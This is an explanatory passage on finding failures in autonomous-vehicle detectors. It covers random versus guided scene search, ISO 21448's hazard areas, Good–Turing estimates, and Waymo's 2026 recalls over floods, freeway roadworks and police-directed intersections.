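A search over scene parameters gives solid evidence when it finds a failure but very little when it doesn't. Suppose a detector fails only when the sun's height, a pedestrian's position and the brightness of the pedestrian's coat each lie in a particular hundredth of their range. That is one scene in a million, so 10,000 random tests have about a 1% chance of finding a failure. A guided search does better if the failure score rises as the scene gets closer to the failure, but not if the detector works perfectly right up to the edge of the failing region.

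A random search that finds no failures still provides the 3/n bound on the failure rate for the distribution the tester chose. A guided search generally doesn't, because each test depends on the earlier ones. A team that wants both a guided search and the bound can reserve part of its budget for random tests. Edited recordings and generated images can fill known gaps in the grid, but they are limited by their source, such as a set of daytime photographs or the images used to train a generative network.

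### ISO 21448 and unknown hazards

An international standard, *ISO 21448* (2022), deals with hazards that arise although nothing in the vehicle is broken, for instance because a detector doesn't recognise an overturned lorry. It divides scenarios into four areas:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| Unknown | Area 4 | Area 3 |

Developers have to reduce the risk in area 2 by improving the system or restricting where it drives. They also have to search for scenarios in area 3 until they have evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. The standard does not expect them to find every one.

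Grids and solvers can produce combinations that nobody had considered, such as a dog on a motorway in fog at night, but they cannot add an attribute that nobody listed. Random samples of real driving can include unlisted attributes, but somebody has to notice when one causes a failure.

The Good–Turing estimate applies here if the tester counts kinds of failure instead of kinds of scene. Suppose a fleet drives a million kilometres and 12 kinds of failure each occur exactly once. A new kind should then occur about every 83,000 kilometres. This quantifies part of area 3, but it holds only for the same software on the same roads.

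### Waymo's recalls in 2026

Manufacturers in the United States must report safety defects to NHTSA, the national road-safety regulator. Waymo's reports from 2026 show what kinds of gap remain in a large fleet, but they do not describe the company's tests, so they cannot show that any particular method failed.

On 20 April, an unoccupied Waymo vehicle came to a flooded section of a 40 mph road. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the vehicle detected water that might be impassable, slowed, and drove on. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles. A test of perception alone might have counted this scene as a pass, because the software detected the water and its mistake was to drive on.

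As an interim remedy, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to keep its vehicles away from faster roads when and where the flood risk was higher. This improves coverage by reducing the number of scenes to test, since those outside the permitted conditions no longer count. It works as long as Waymo can predict where the water will be.

The second recall concerned roadworks on freeways and covered 3,871 vehicles. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists these events:

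- On 11 April, one vehicle in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into a planned construction zone, and on 19 April five more did. The vehicles had not recognised the signs.
- On 18 May, seven vehicles in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes.

Waymo says that in the May events the software wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. Perception was therefore at least part of the problem in Phoenix and possibly in California.

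These 13 events happened on only three days. All the vehicles run much the same software, so a construction site that causes one to fail will probably cause the next one to fail too. The formula for failure rates assumes independent tests, but a fleet's failures on the same day in the same region are not independent.

Waymo installed new software on all affected vehicles between 16 and 29 June to recognise construction zones better and give them higher priority. In November, it issued another recall over closed freeway lanes. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that this recall covered 4,488 vehicles and that 11 further incidents occurred between 1 October and 9 November, without collisions or injuries. California barred Waymo from its freeways, and the company stopped freeway driving nationwide while it worked on a fix.

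Any sensible grid would include floods and roadworks, and the June software dealt specifically with construction zones. The gap was in particular versions of these familiar scenes, which an attribute such as "lane closed: yes" treats as the same.

Waymo's other November recall involved the order of events. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* describes a collision that occurred after a vehicle followed a police officer's directions at an intersection and something then briefly blocked its view of the officer. The system could correctly interpret single images with the officer visible and with the officer hidden, but an engineer needs the whole sequence to test whether it still accounts for the officer once hidden.
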